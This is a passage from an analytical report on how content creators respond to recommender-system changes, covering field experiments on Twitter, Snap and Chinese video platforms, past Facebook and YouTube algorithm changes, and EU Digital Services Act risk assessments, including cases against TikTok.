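The estimates vary greatly with the statistical method. Dividing the extra tweets by the extra engagements gives 0.0015 tweets per engagement. A model that lets both the response and the amount of extra engagement vary by user gives an average of 0.042, almost 30 times as high. One likely reason is that much of the extra engagement went to large accounts, for which another like means little. If a policy gave every user 100 more engagements, the first method would predict 0.15 extra tweets per user and the second would predict 4.2.

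The flexible model's estimates also varied widely between people. One more engagement added about 8 seconds of activity on average, but 2.4 minutes for the most responsive 1% of users. More than a quarter of users had a negative estimated response. The most responsive users tended to have older accounts and more followers, and to use Twitter less regularly than others.

### More exposure, slightly more content

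*Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, by Hu, Huang and Zhang, studies two experiments that a large Asian short-video platform ran in 2022. The researchers define small creators as those who have never had more than about a thousand followers, about 99% of creators on the platform. In one experiment, the platform gave some small creators' videos more weight in the ranking. These creators got 265.65% more exposure than the control group and made 5.87% more videos. They also uploaded on 2.89% more days and replied more to comments, and the researchers found no decline in the quality of their videos.

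The increase in output is small next to the increase in exposure. This is also true of the results from Twitter and of the comparison at Snap that Shen and colleagues made:

| Experiment | Change for creators | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, Snap | 32.1% less view time | 2.4% fewer items |
| Hu and colleagues, short-video platform | 265.65% more exposure | 5.87% more videos |
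| Mummalaneni and colleagues, Twitter | 170% more engagement on average | 1.7% more tweets |

If every doubling raises output by the same percentage, these figures imply an increase of about 4% per doubling at Snap, 3% on the short-video platform and 1% on Twitter. These estimates are rough. The Snap figure comes from a loss of audience, and people may react differently to a gain. Twitter measured output after the boost had ended. On the short-video platform, boosted creators may have taken some viewers from the control group, which would account for part of the gap in exposure.

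Who responds most also differs between the experiments. On the short-video platform, the more popular small creators responded most. LinkedIn's model predicted the largest response from people who visit about once a month and from members who have not contributed lately. An auditor should therefore not assume that a result from one platform applies to another.

### Fewer stars in the feed, more uploads

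What people watch also affects how much they make. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, in *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, ran an eight-day experiment in January 2021 on a video platform that now has more than 380 million daily users. The platform chose a random 15% of its most popular creators, fewer than 0.05% of all creators, and stopped recommending their videos to a tenth of its users. Another tenth served as the control group.

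The researchers analysed 100,000 users who had both watched and uploaded videos in the previous month. In the treatment group, the typical recommended creator had about 26% fewer followers than in the control group. Treated users spent 1.34% less time watching but uploaded 2.71% more videos.

This increase does not seem to come from greater exposure. The platform changed what treated users watched, not how it ranked their own videos. They ended the experiment with about as many followers as the control group, and their uploads did not get detectably more likes, comments or shares. Zeng and colleagues offer two explanations, which the experiment cannot separate: users who watch less have more time to make videos, and users who see less popular creators may feel they have a better chance of success.

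An ordinary test that splits users can therefore detect one kind of creator response, provided that many users also create, but it misses another. If the platform stopped recommending these stars altogether, less popular creators would gain views, and the results in the table suggest they would make slightly more videos in response. That increase would add to the one Zeng and colleagues measured.

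The second experiment that Hu and colleagues studied changed what people saw in the opposite direction, by removing half of small creators' videos from the pool of candidates for some viewers. Those viewers watched 0.33% more on average. Less active viewers watched more, while active viewers, who apparently care more about variety, watched less. Both experiments suggest that popular creators keep the average person watching. A platform that judged its ranking only by average watch time would tend to favour those creators further, and would not notice the uploads it lost.

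### Forecasting policies that nobody has tried

Zeng and colleagues wanted to know how popular the recommended creators should be, but they couldn't answer that by comparing only two policies. So they built a structural model, a set of equations for how people make choices, and estimated its parameters from data. Researchers can change one condition in such a model and recalculate what people would do.

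In this model, users divide their free time between watching, uploading and everything else. Leaving out random differences between people and days,

value of watching for x hours = (a₀ + a₁ × log of recommended creators' popularity) × ln(x + 1)

value of uploading y videos = (b₀ + b₁ × recommended creators' popularity ÷ own popularity) × y

Popularity is a person's number of followers, and each hour spent on something else is worth 1. The time needed for uploading rises faster than the number of videos. The estimates of a₁ are positive, so people watch more when the recommended creators are more popular. The estimates of b₁ are negative, so people upload less when those creators are far more popular than they are.

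As an invented example, suppose a user's first video takes an hour to make, b₀ is 1.35 and b₁ is −0.1. If recommended creators are four times as popular as the user, the video is worth 0.95 hours to the user, who doesn't make it. If they are three times as popular, it is worth 1.05 hours, and the user makes it.

The researchers estimated these numbers for four types of user and tried other policies. They measured success as watch time plus a fixed value for each upload, which the platform keeps confidential. Their baseline policy is based only on watch time and sets the typical recommended creator at the 99th percentile of popularity among available videos. Lowering this to the 94th percentile for everyone raised the total value by 5%, and choosing a level for each type of user raised it by 7%. The best level was the 71st percentile for the third of users whose uploading was most sensitive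 to others' popularity, and the 98th or 99th for the rest.

Zeng and colleagues checked their model by simulating their own experiment. The model predicted a 1.89% fall in watching and a 3.54% rise in uploads, which gives effect ratios of 1.4 and 1.3. They consider this a close match. But they had estimated the model on data from the same eight days, so the check doesn't show how well it predicts the effects of a new policy. Moving a third of users from the 99th to the 71st percentile is also probably a much bigger change than the one they tested.

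The model also attributes the whole increase in uploads to the comparison with other creators, although the experiment left the cause open. In its equations, watching less does not make uploading more attractive as long as users spend some time on other things. If uploads actually rise because people who watch less have more time, the forecasts could be badly wrong. For example, if a policy recommended little-known creators whose videos suited each viewer so well that watch time didn't fall, the model would predict more uploads, although nobody would have more time to make them.

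To test whether free time affects uploads, a platform could find two sets of creators who are equally popular but hold viewers' attention for different lengths of time. It could then recommend one set to one group of users and the other set to a second group. If the groups' uploads differ, free time probably matters.

The model also keeps every creator's popularity fixed. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a launch would change it, because creators who got more recommendations would gain followers. The sample included only people who already made videos, whereas most users seldom upload anything and might respond to a change by watching less.

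### A bedtime reminder that kept people watching

The recommender can respond to an experiment too, and its response may outlast the experiment. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms in spring 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. For about a week, the platform raised these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a tenth of its users. The boost stopped for each user after one reminder.

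About 18% of users in the treatment group got a reminder, compared with 2% in the control group. During the campaign, the treatment group's late-night use was 14.75% higher and its total use was 2.18% higher. Total use stayed roughly 1% higher for another six weeks. In the eighth week after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

A typical user of this platform receives about 400 videos a day, so one extra reminder is a tiny change. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content, so it had little data on whether they liked it and no basis for showing them more. When these users watched the reminders, the recommender gained data on their tastes and changed their later feeds.

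Several results support this explanation. The effect continued after the boost ended, and categories whose audiences overlap with celebrity entertainment gained a larger share of people's feeds. Gaming videos' share, for example, was about 4% higher than in the control group over the next eight weeks. Use of live streams, which are outside the short-video ranking, did not change, and neither did the behaviour of people who never opened the app late at night.

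However, the researchers could not inspect what the recommender had learned. People also became more likely to watch the videos they were offered in almost every category, including those unrelated to celebrities. Luo and colleagues think the recommender got better at choosing videos within categories, but they can't fully rule out that the reminders made people feel closer to the platform. Celebrity recommendations rose most among users who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content, as their theory predicts, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

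If the explanation is right, an auditor cannot assume that reversing a change will restore the old feed. The same is true of ending a small experiment, which may still affect the model that runs after it. The exposure game would not capture this effect because its recommender is fixed at the start.

### When both groups train the same model

The platform's recommender learns from all its users together, so what it learned from treated users may have affected the control group's recommendations. Popular reminder videos could also have gained higher scores for everyone. For example, if the new information raised treated users' watch time by 4% and control users' by 1%, the experiment would show a gain of 3%. Luo and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as lower bounds. They expect the bias to be small, because only a tenth of users were in the treatment group and each user's recommendations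 depend largely on their own history.

With other policies, shared training could reverse the result. Suppose a platform tests a policy that adds random videos to the feed to learn more about people's tastes. Treated users watch 2% less because many of the random videos don't interest them, but what the model learns makes everyone watch 3% more. Treated users end up watching 1% more than before, and control users 3% more. The test shows a loss of about 2%, although a launch would bring a gain.

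A platform can avoid this by training a separate model on each group's data. But a group with 1% of users would then have only 1% of the data, and its recommendations might be worse for that reason alone.

### From exposure to output

Field experiments can measure the size of some of creators' responses, which equilibrium models do not. An auditor could predict how a policy will redistribute views and then apply a response of, say, 3% more videos per doubling of views. Suppose two groups of creators make the same number of videos, and the policy will double one group's views and halve the other's. The first group would make about 3% more videos and the second about 3% fewer, so the total would hardly change. The total rises only if the policy moves views towards creators who respond more strongly than those who lose them. The auditor therefore needs separate estimates for different kinds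 of creator, and the average response is of limited use.

Almost all the measurements are of quantity, such as the number of videos, tweets, active creators or days with an upload. When researchers assessed quality, they mostly relied on likes, comments, shares or followers. None of these field experiments tested whether creators changed their subject, became angrier or started to imitate one another, the changes that the exposure game and the clickbait models predict. The student contests did examine what people wrote, but on a much smaller scale.

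Platforms could already fill this gap. They compute an embedding for each new post, so they could check whether boosted creators' later posts move closer to the posts that did well. They could also randomly choose some cooking creators, boost only the football videos that those creators make, and count how many switch to football. This experiment would measure how readily creators change topic for more views, whereas the exposure game assumes that they all will. It would include too few creators to show where the whole market would settle.

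## What creators did after past algorithm changes

Platforms have often changed what they reward, and in some cases there are records of how creators responded. An auditor can use these as test cases and ask whether any model of creators would have predicted the response from what the platform knew beforehand. The answers here are judgements made in hindsight, when it is easy to find a model that fits the outcome. Several of the best-measured cases involve payments or feedback instead of ranking, but they show how creators react to a lasting change rather than a short experiment.

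### Facebook rewards conversation

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family over professionally made content. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, describes the points system that Facebook used to measure success. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. It ranked posts in the feed to produce as much of this interaction as possible.

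Facebook predicted the immediate effects well. Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on Facebook, and they did. Adam Mosseri, who ran the feed, warned that pages would lose reach, especially those whose posts drew few reactions or comments. In the first half of 2018, BuzzFeed's traffic was 13% lower than in the previous six months, and Breitbart's was 46% lower. Facebook also wanted to reverse a decline in comments, likes and reshares during 2017, though it publicised this motive less. The change slowed the fall in comments.

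In his warning, Mosseri also told publishers how to keep their reach. Social News Desk quotes the warning in *Facebook’s News Feed Change and Your Newsroom*, then promises clients more specific strategies to "build and measure" these interactions.

That autumn, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive content and that his staff felt pressure to make "bad content or underperform". He cited a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If Facebook counted all those comments as significant, they were worth 480,000 points before any multipliers, the same as 480,000 likes.

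In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told them that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

All of this evidence is testimony. BuzzFeed had lost traffic and wanted the change undone, and the Polish figure is one team's estimate about its own party's posts. The documents don't name the party, so nobody outside Facebook can check the estimate by counting its posts. Still, publishers and parties in several countries gave similar accounts, and a party has little to gain from admitting that it attacks its opponents more. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months, but that period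 began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before the feed changed.

Most of the measured effects are on what people engaged with. Shaw's *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement* used Meta's data on American users from 2017 to 2019. The gap in engagement between unreliable and reliable news had been stable for months, then jumped in favour of unreliable news when Facebook made the change. Divisive articles also gained. Shaw attributes this to Facebook showing people more posts from like-minded connections. But the change also rewarded comments and reshares, which could have favoured divisive news directly, so the evidence for the effect is stronger than the evidence for Shaw's explanation.

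Other researchers found that shares of local Republican parties' posts doubled relative to shares of local Democratic parties' posts in the first half of 2019, although the Democrats posted more often (Engadget, *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*). They thought the new ranking might have caused this but could not be sure.

Engagement can shift towards divisive posts even if nobody writes more of them, so neither result shows that publishers or parties wrote angrier posts. Researchers could test the Polish claim by rating the tone of each party's Facebook posts before and after January 2018 and comparing any change with the change in its Twitter posts.

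Facebook's data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshares amplified angry voices. They focused on a component called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's rank if people were likely to comment on it or share it further down a chain of reshares. Facebook reduced this component for civic and health information in spring 2020, after early tests showed that this limited the spread of false content. Zuckerberg resisted making a broader change if it would reduce engagement. In August 2021, the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares for political content.

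In hindsight, the clickbait model of Immorlica and colleagues could have predicted the direction of the publishers' response, because creators in the model add whatever raises engagement and takes little effort. Facebook would have needed to know which kinds of post drew the most comments, which it could have found in its logs, and how easily publishers could change their tone. A party that writes short posts can change its tone with almost no effort.

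### YouTube hides the dislikes

In November 2021, YouTube hid videos' dislike counts from the public. Viewers could still press the button, and creators could still see their own counts. YouTube (2021) said it had tested the change first and confirmed that "dislike attacks", in which people coordinate to drive up a video's dislike count, hit smaller channels more often. The attacks decreased when the count was hidden. YouTube's Matt Koval, quoted by PremiumBeat, said the company had seen no noticeable difference in viewership.

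*Gender Bias, Feedback, and Productivity* (Freimane, 2024) measured what creators did after YouTube hid the counts. It used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an outcome in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. The unaffected group's change is used to estimate what would have happened anyway. The main difficulty is that YouTube hid the counts for everyone at once, so no group was unaffected.

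Freimane compared female creators with male creators. Before the change, women had been getting more dislikes than men for similar videos. After the change, dislikes on women's videos fell by 21% relative to men's. Women's uploads rose by 8.4% relative to men's (95% confidence interval: about 1% to 18%), and their views rose by 15.5%.

These figures are relative to men, so if women had uploaded 4% more and men 4% less, the comparison would still show a gain of about 8% for women. Freimane has to assume that men and women react the same way to the removal of the counts. As a check, she looked at Japan and Korea, where women had not been getting more dislikes than men, and found no detectable effect on uploads or views. All the channels had appeared at least once among YouTube's trending videos, so the result may not apply to the small channels that YouTube particularly wanted to protect.

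The gain in views doesn't contradict Koval, because women could have gained some of those views from men without changing the total. YouTube's test would also have missed any extra uploads, because it compared groups of viewers.

None of the game-theoretic models of creators includes dislikes. The closest is Yao and colleagues' posting model, if an auditor counts the prospect of an attack as part of the model's cost of posting. Creators then post more when that cost falls. To predict who would respond, YouTube would have needed to break down the attacks by creators' gender as well as channel size, and to know how much the attacks discouraged people.

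### Losing income and losing personalisation

Since February 2018, YouTube has required creators to have at least 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year to share in advertising revenue. Creators already in the programme who fell short lost that revenue. This rule created a better comparison than the hidden dislikes did, because channels just below the threshold, with 980 subscribers for example, are much like those just above it, with 1,020.

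*Platform Partnership Programs and Content Supply* (Abou El-Komboz, Kerkhof and Loh, 2023) compared 484 German channels on either side of the partner programme's subscriber threshold. Channels that lost access to the programme used a narrower range of keywords and uploaded 2.8 fewer videos a month over the next six months, a very large effect given an average of 3.2. The size of the effect is uncertain because only about a fifth of the channels had enough subscribers to stay in the programme. The comparison also leaves out channels that had disappeared by late 2020.

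Any model in which creators weigh rewards against costs would have predicted that uploads would fall. But an auditor who knew only the affected creators' earnings would probably have predicted a much smaller fall, since YouTube said that 99% of them had been earning less than $100 a year. Abou El-Komboz and colleagues think the loss of status mattered too, partly because the fall was concentrated among creators who had been on YouTube longest.

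In January 2020, to settle a case about children's privacy, YouTube switched off personalised recommendations, search results and advertising for videos made for children, along with comments. *COPPAcalypse?* (Johnson, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared American children's channels with other channels in a sample of 5,066. The children's channels released 18% fewer videos, reused more old material and got 20% fewer views. Channels that made both kinds of video shifted towards videos for older viewers, and smaller channels cut their output most.

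That shift slightly weakens the comparison because it brought new competition to the channels that were supposed to be unaffected. Johnson and colleagues also can't separate the effect of losing personalised recommendations from the effect of losing personalised ads.

An auditor could have predicted the fall in output from evidence available in 2019, when some creators tried turning off personalised ads and their ad prices fell by 60% to 90%. The auditor could have predicted that small channels would suffer most by using the model of Mladenov and colleagues, in which creators with too little exposure leave. Using that model would have required an estimate of how many views each channel got from personalised recommendations.

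### A rule that creators had overlooked

YouTube used to allow one advertising break in videos shorter than ten minutes and any number in longer ones. Many creators didn't know this until November 2015, when a new editing tool made the option obvious. *Advertising and Content Differentiation* (Kerkhof, 2021) studied German creators who had typically made shorter videos. Their videos showed no unusual cluster at ten minutes before the new tool, but many ran just past ten minutes afterwards.

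These creators also changed their subjects. Kerkhof counted a video as mainstream if it had a keyword among the 1% that drew the most views in its category that month. When creators gained the option of extra ad breaks, their probability of making mainstream videos fell by 20 percentage points, or about half. Her explanation is that viewers who dislike ads can easily switch to another mainstream channel but have fewer alternatives in a niche.

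Creators who want more ad breaks can choose to make longer videos, so a simple comparison would mix the effect of the rule with the effect of wanting money. Kerkhof dealt with this by using how close each creator's videos were to the ten-minute mark before the tool appeared, since adding two minutes is easier than adding seven.

A model with fully informed creators would have predicted the cluster at ten minutes, but years too early. To get the timing right, the auditor would have needed to know how many creators had noticed the rule. The move into niches is harder to predict because the exposure game has no advertising, so creators in it have no reason to change subject when the number of ad breaks changes. A suitable model would need data on how readily viewers leave a channel when it shows more ads.

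YouTube cut the threshold to eight minutes in July 2020, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Turns On Post-Roll Ads By Default On All 10-Minute, Monetizing Videos* (2021). By then the rule was well known, and an auditor with Kerkhof's results could have predicted that videos would start to cluster at eight minutes.

### Publishers who lost their audience and kept posting

Some creators hardly respond at all. From 2021 until January 2025, Facebook reduced the visibility of news and political content. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, followed 40 American news organisations and 21 pages unrelated to news, such as restaurant chains and sports leagues. Reactions to news posts fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, a much larger change than in 2018, while reactions to the other pages rose by 78%. The news organisations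 still posted at least as often as before.

Measuring news against the other pages gives a fall of 88%. This comparison rules out a general decline in activity on Facebook, but it may overstate the loss because the other pages compete with news for places in the same feeds.

The experiment on small video creators suggests that output falls by roughly 3% each time an audience halves. At that rate, a 78% loss of audience would reduce output by only about 6%, but even that reduction didn't appear. A likely reason is that newspapers write articles for their own sites anyway, and posting a link on Facebook takes almost no extra work. A model in which creators leave below some level of exposure could have predicted this, but only if the auditor had set the threshold for news organisations close to zero. That would have required knowing how much work a post takes them and how much they depend on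 Facebook. Talaga and colleagues counted posts and reactions, so their results don't show whether publishers changed what they wrote about.

### Inferring a change from a dashboard

Creators often have to work out for themselves that a platform has changed its algorithm. In late 2025, people who manage YouTube channels compared their analytics and noticed that views of older Shorts, YouTube's short videos, had dropped suddenly in September. Mario Joos, who runs the company behind a large channel, said that views on "dozens of channels" had fallen for Shorts more than 30 days old but had not changed for newer ones. Tubefilter's *The YouTube Shorts algorithm appears to have changed to prioritize newer uploads* (2025) reported these claims before Google had commented.

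The sharp division by video age makes a change in ranking more plausible than a seasonal dip, which should affect new videos too. But people are more likely to share a chart that shows a collapse, so these channels may not be typical. The creator Tim Chesney predicted that the change would push people "to produce more instead of better", but nobody in the report had measured whether creators were uploading more.

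The forecast isn't obviously right. Suppose a creator posts one Short a month, and each gets 100 views a month for ten months. With ten videos in circulation, the creator gets 1,000 views a month. The platform then gives all those views to videos less than a month old. If everyone keeps posting at the same rate, each new Short gets 1,000 views in its first month and none after that. Each video still gets 1,000 views in total, so the total reward for making one more is the same as before.

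But a creator who takes a month off now loses 1,000 views immediately, instead of 100 a month for ten months, and a video good enough to attract viewers for years no longer gets the chance. The second effect supports the "instead of better" half of Chesney's forecast. The auditor could predict it with the model of Jagadeesan and colleagues, in which quality costs money, by calculating the reward over a video's whole life. That would require data on views by age of video under both policies, which YouTube has for every channel but creators can see only for their own.

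### When AI makes videos cheap

The YouTube cases with measured effects and the LinkedIn and Twitter experiments all date from 2021 or earlier. Creators have since gained AI tools that let them make videos with much less work. A large Chinese video platform introduced its own in early 2024 for its Local Life section. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Scale over Preference* that about 35% of the section's active creators used it over the following year, and that AI-made videos accounted for about 30% of uploads.

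Researchers matched 2,497 creators who had just started using an AI video tool with similar creators who hadn't. Over two months, the AI users typically uploaded four more videos than the others, but their total views were about the same. In a separate comparison of similar videos, viewers were 7.6 percentage points less likely to watch an AI-made one past the platform's minimum time. The recommender also showed AI-made videos less, and reduced their exposure further as more were uploaded. The creators chose whether to use the tool, so some may have been planning to post more anyway.

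The posting model of Yao and colleagues can produce this pattern. In the earlier example with 100 identical users and τ = 1, creators A and B make about 20 posts each, and B gets 27% of the attention. Suppose an AI tool halves the work B puts into each post but also makes each post half as likely to win attention from a rival post. B then makes about 40 posts and still gets 27% of the attention. A platform could have predicted the direction of the change before releasing the tool by running a small trial to measure how much work the tool saved and how viewers rated the results.

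Older estimates of creators' responses may no longer apply. If creators used to respond weakly to extra views because videos took too long to make, they should respond more strongly now that AI tools make production faster. If they lacked ideas or interest, faster tools may make little difference. Shi and colleagues didn't vary creators' exposure at random, so their data can't settle this. A platform could repeat the experiment of boosting small creators, also randomly assign access to AI tools, and compare the responses of creators with and without access.

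Cheaper production with AI tools could also make the exposure game's assumption of equal skill more realistic, because a cooking channel can use them to make a football video without a camera, a pitch or any players. Creators may then converge on popular subjects faster than they did after past changes.

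## What regulators require and what platforms disclose

The public learned how Facebook's 2018 points system worked, and what political parties told Facebook's researchers about it, from internal documents that reached a newspaper. The European Union's Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of some changes before release and to publish the assessments. But companies can largely choose their own methods, and a case against TikTok shows how little a published assessment may reveal about what a recommender does.

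### The duties in the act

Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks that come from the design, functioning or use of their services. They must do so at least once a year and before deploying "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks.

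The risks fall into four groups: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, civic discourse and public security; and harm to health, minors and well-being, including gender-based violence. The final text from the Council of the European Union requires companies to consider how the design of their recommender influences each risk, and lists this factor first.

The act has no separate group for creators' reactions, but some would fall within its four groups, and it covers "foreseeable" negative effects as well as actual ones. If giving comments more weight leads parties to publish more attacks, as the Polish party's team described, that affects civic discourse. If a change drives small news outlets off a platform, that affects media pluralism, which the act lists among the fundamental rights. A creator's switch from football to cooking videos would probably not fall within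 any of the groups.

Article 35 requires companies to reduce the risks they find with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. These may include testing and adapting the recommender, but companies have no general duty to do so.

Article 37 requires each company to pay an independent organisation to audit, at least once a year, whether it has met its duties under the act. If the audit opinion isn't positive, the company has a month to report how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. Auditors sometimes disagree with the companies that pay them. Scott and Jahangir's *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026) reports that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running and rejected its reasons for refusing site-wide age checks. Article 37 requires auditors to judge compliance, but it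 doesn't require them to make their own forecast of what a new ranking policy will do.

The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators, says companies must publish all these reports, including any assessment they made before deploying a new functionality. Companies may remove confidential information from the public versions, but regulators get the full ones. Companies must also keep the supporting documents for at least three years and hand them over on request. If a platform based its assessment on a simulation, the regulator could therefore ask to see the assumptions and results.

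### Which changes count as critical

A company has to decide whether a change is likely to have a critical impact before it does the assessment that would measure that impact. Article 34 sets no threshold for a critical impact and doesn't specify whether a new weight in an existing formula is a "functionality". X's reply boost of July 2026 changed one weight. Facebook's 2018 change kept the same feed and buttons, yet publishers and political parties in several countries said it affected what they posted. A company that took "functionality" to mean a new feature would assess neither change in advance.

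Small changes can also add up. If a platform raises its reply weight by 5% twenty times in a year, no single increase looks critical, but the final weight is 2.65 times the original. The yearly assessment should reveal the total increase, though creators may have adapted to it by then.

The clearest case so far involved a new feature, the rewards programme in TikTok Lite, an app that TikTok launched in France and Spain in April 2024. Users earned points for watching videos, liking them and following creators, and could exchange the points for rewards such as gift vouchers. On April 22, the European Commission, which enforces these duties, opened proceedings. It said that TikTok should have assessed the programme's risks before the launch, especially the risk of addiction, and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later. In August it made a binding commitment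 to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently, and the Commission closed the case without ruling on whether TikTok had broken the law.

The case shows that the Commission expects an assessment before a platform starts paying people to engage, but not what it would expect before a change in ranking weights. The two aren't fully separate, because if people follow accounts to earn vouchers, the recommender may treat those follows as signs of interest and change what it shows them.

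The Commission has also sought information about ordinary ranking changes. In January 2025 it asked X for internal documents on its recommender and recent changes to it, and ordered the company to preserve documents on future changes, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments on the DSA*. A dated record of changes would help anyone checking a forecast. Without one, researchers have to infer changes from their effects, like the YouTube channel managers who inferred one from their falling view counts.

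### Which methods are good enough

A risk assessment must be specific to the service and proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks. Recital 90, part of the act's preamble, adds that companies should use the best available information and scientific insights, and test their assumptions with the groups that the risks affect most. Creators could be one of those groups, since the act's definition of a service's users includes people who publish on it. The recital doesn't name a technique, so a company could interview people, run an A/B test, build a simulator or do none of these.

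In its July 2026 report, the Board describes the measures that companies say they use but does not call any of them good or best practice. It also says that nothing in the report is guidance on complying with Articles 34 and 35. Future editions are supposed to identify best practices.

Meßmer and Degeling warned in 2023 that the lack of guidance could encourage "audit-washing", in which platforms use audits to legitimise what they already do. They propose a four-step audit: study the platform and decide whom to involve, define scenarios, measure them, and write up the results so that others can reproduce them. A scenario turns a broad risk into a testable claim by specifying who might be harmed, how, by which part of the platform, and with what wider effect. In their example, a social media timeline shows a young adult in a personal crisis far too much content about self-harm, and the wider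 effect is more mental health crises among young adults.

The same approach would work for creators. Before raising the weight on comments, a platform could test a scenario in which political parties post more attacks within six months. It could check its logs to see whether attacks draw more comments than other posts, and use a model of creators to predict whether switching to attacks would benefit the parties. Records from an earlier change would give some idea of how fast parties react. If the platform relied on a simulator, it could reasonably use back-tests to show that it had tested its assumptions, although the act doesn't require back-tests.

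### One rating for many risks

On November 6, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its recommender leads users into "rabbit holes" or taken effective measures against them (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). Rabbit holes are long runs of similar videos that can harm people's mental health.

Officials said they had examined about 20,000 videos with help from specialists in mental health and system design, Martin reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (2026). They deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. Watching hundreds of such clips in a row may be harmful even if watching one is not.

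TikTok had already recognised this risk in its 2025 risk report, which uses the term "Concentrated Content". According to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026), the company acknowledges in the report that recommendations based on past engagement can narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing can harm them even if every video complies with its rules.

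But TikTok rated Concentrated Content only as part of a category called "Online Engagement Risks", which also included extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rated the category's severity as medium-high, harm as likely, and the overall risk as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. These ratings don't show how many diet videos a teenager gets after watching one, or whether the videos become more extreme. Isola found little information in the report on either point.

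TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", a set of models that avoid recommending one video after another on certain themes. The report doesn't state how much repetition the models allow. To support the medium rating, TikTok cites the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. That number doesn't show whether dispersion works, because dispersion deals with videos the rules permit, such as many diet videos. Isola notes that TikTok reports how many people use the controls it gives them, but not whether those controls work.

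TikTok could provide the missing evidence by turning off dispersion for randomly chosen users and comparing the share of users in each group who get at least ten diet videos in an hour. If the share were 4% without dispersion and 3% with it, dispersion would prevent a quarter of these cases.

TikTok seems to have had a comparison like this. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal review, which says TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide.

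A control group lets a platform measure whether a safeguard works, but its members go without that protection during the test. This is a strong reason to keep the group small and the test short. TikTok would need only about 5,300 people in each group, a tiny fraction of its users, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 4% and 3%.

The Commission concluded from its own tests that dispersion is ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. It is keeping its test methods secret, so outsiders can't yet judge this evidence either.

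TikTok called the Commission's findings on rabbit holes "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distort its platform's architecture, Chan reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (2026). In February, when the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed addictive features such as infinite scroll, the company called those findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them by every available means, as Stokel-Walker reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk Under the DSA* (2026). TikTok can now examine the Commission's file on rabbit holes and reply in writing. If the Commission confirms its findings, it could fine TikTok up to 6% of annual turnover in 2027, according to AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026).

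### The remedy would need a forecast too

The European Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, rely more on what users explicitly say they want, make the controls easier to find and regularly test the algorithm. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes these demands from the press release. A proposed EU law, the KIDS Act, would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children.

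Dropping viewing time would be a much bigger change than most that platforms test. TikTok's logs come from a policy that rewards viewing time, so they contain little evidence of how people behave in a feed that ignores it. Users would probably also adapt, as people in the music-player experiment did when they believed the algorithm learned mainly from likes and dislikes, so how they use TikTok's buttons now is a poor guide to how they would use them after the change.

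If TikTok replaced viewing time with another signal, creators would lose a reason to stretch a video or delay its ending. They might start asking viewers for the new signal, as some people on X try to get replies. The redesign could therefore reduce one kind of manipulation and increase another, so TikTok would have a good reason to assess it under Article 34 before release.

### The 2026 risk reports

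Platforms were still publishing their 2026 reports and audits at the start of December. Child safety dominates those published so far, according to Scott and Jahangir. Most companies now compare their child protection with guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, which they had not done a year earlier. Guidelines on testing recommender changes might have a similar effect, although companies can describe their procedures in a regulator's terms without changing what they do.

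Some of the new figures have the same weakness as TikTok's removal numbers. TikTok reports that it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026. Without an estimate of how many it missed, nobody can tell whether it labelled most AI-generated videos or only a small share.

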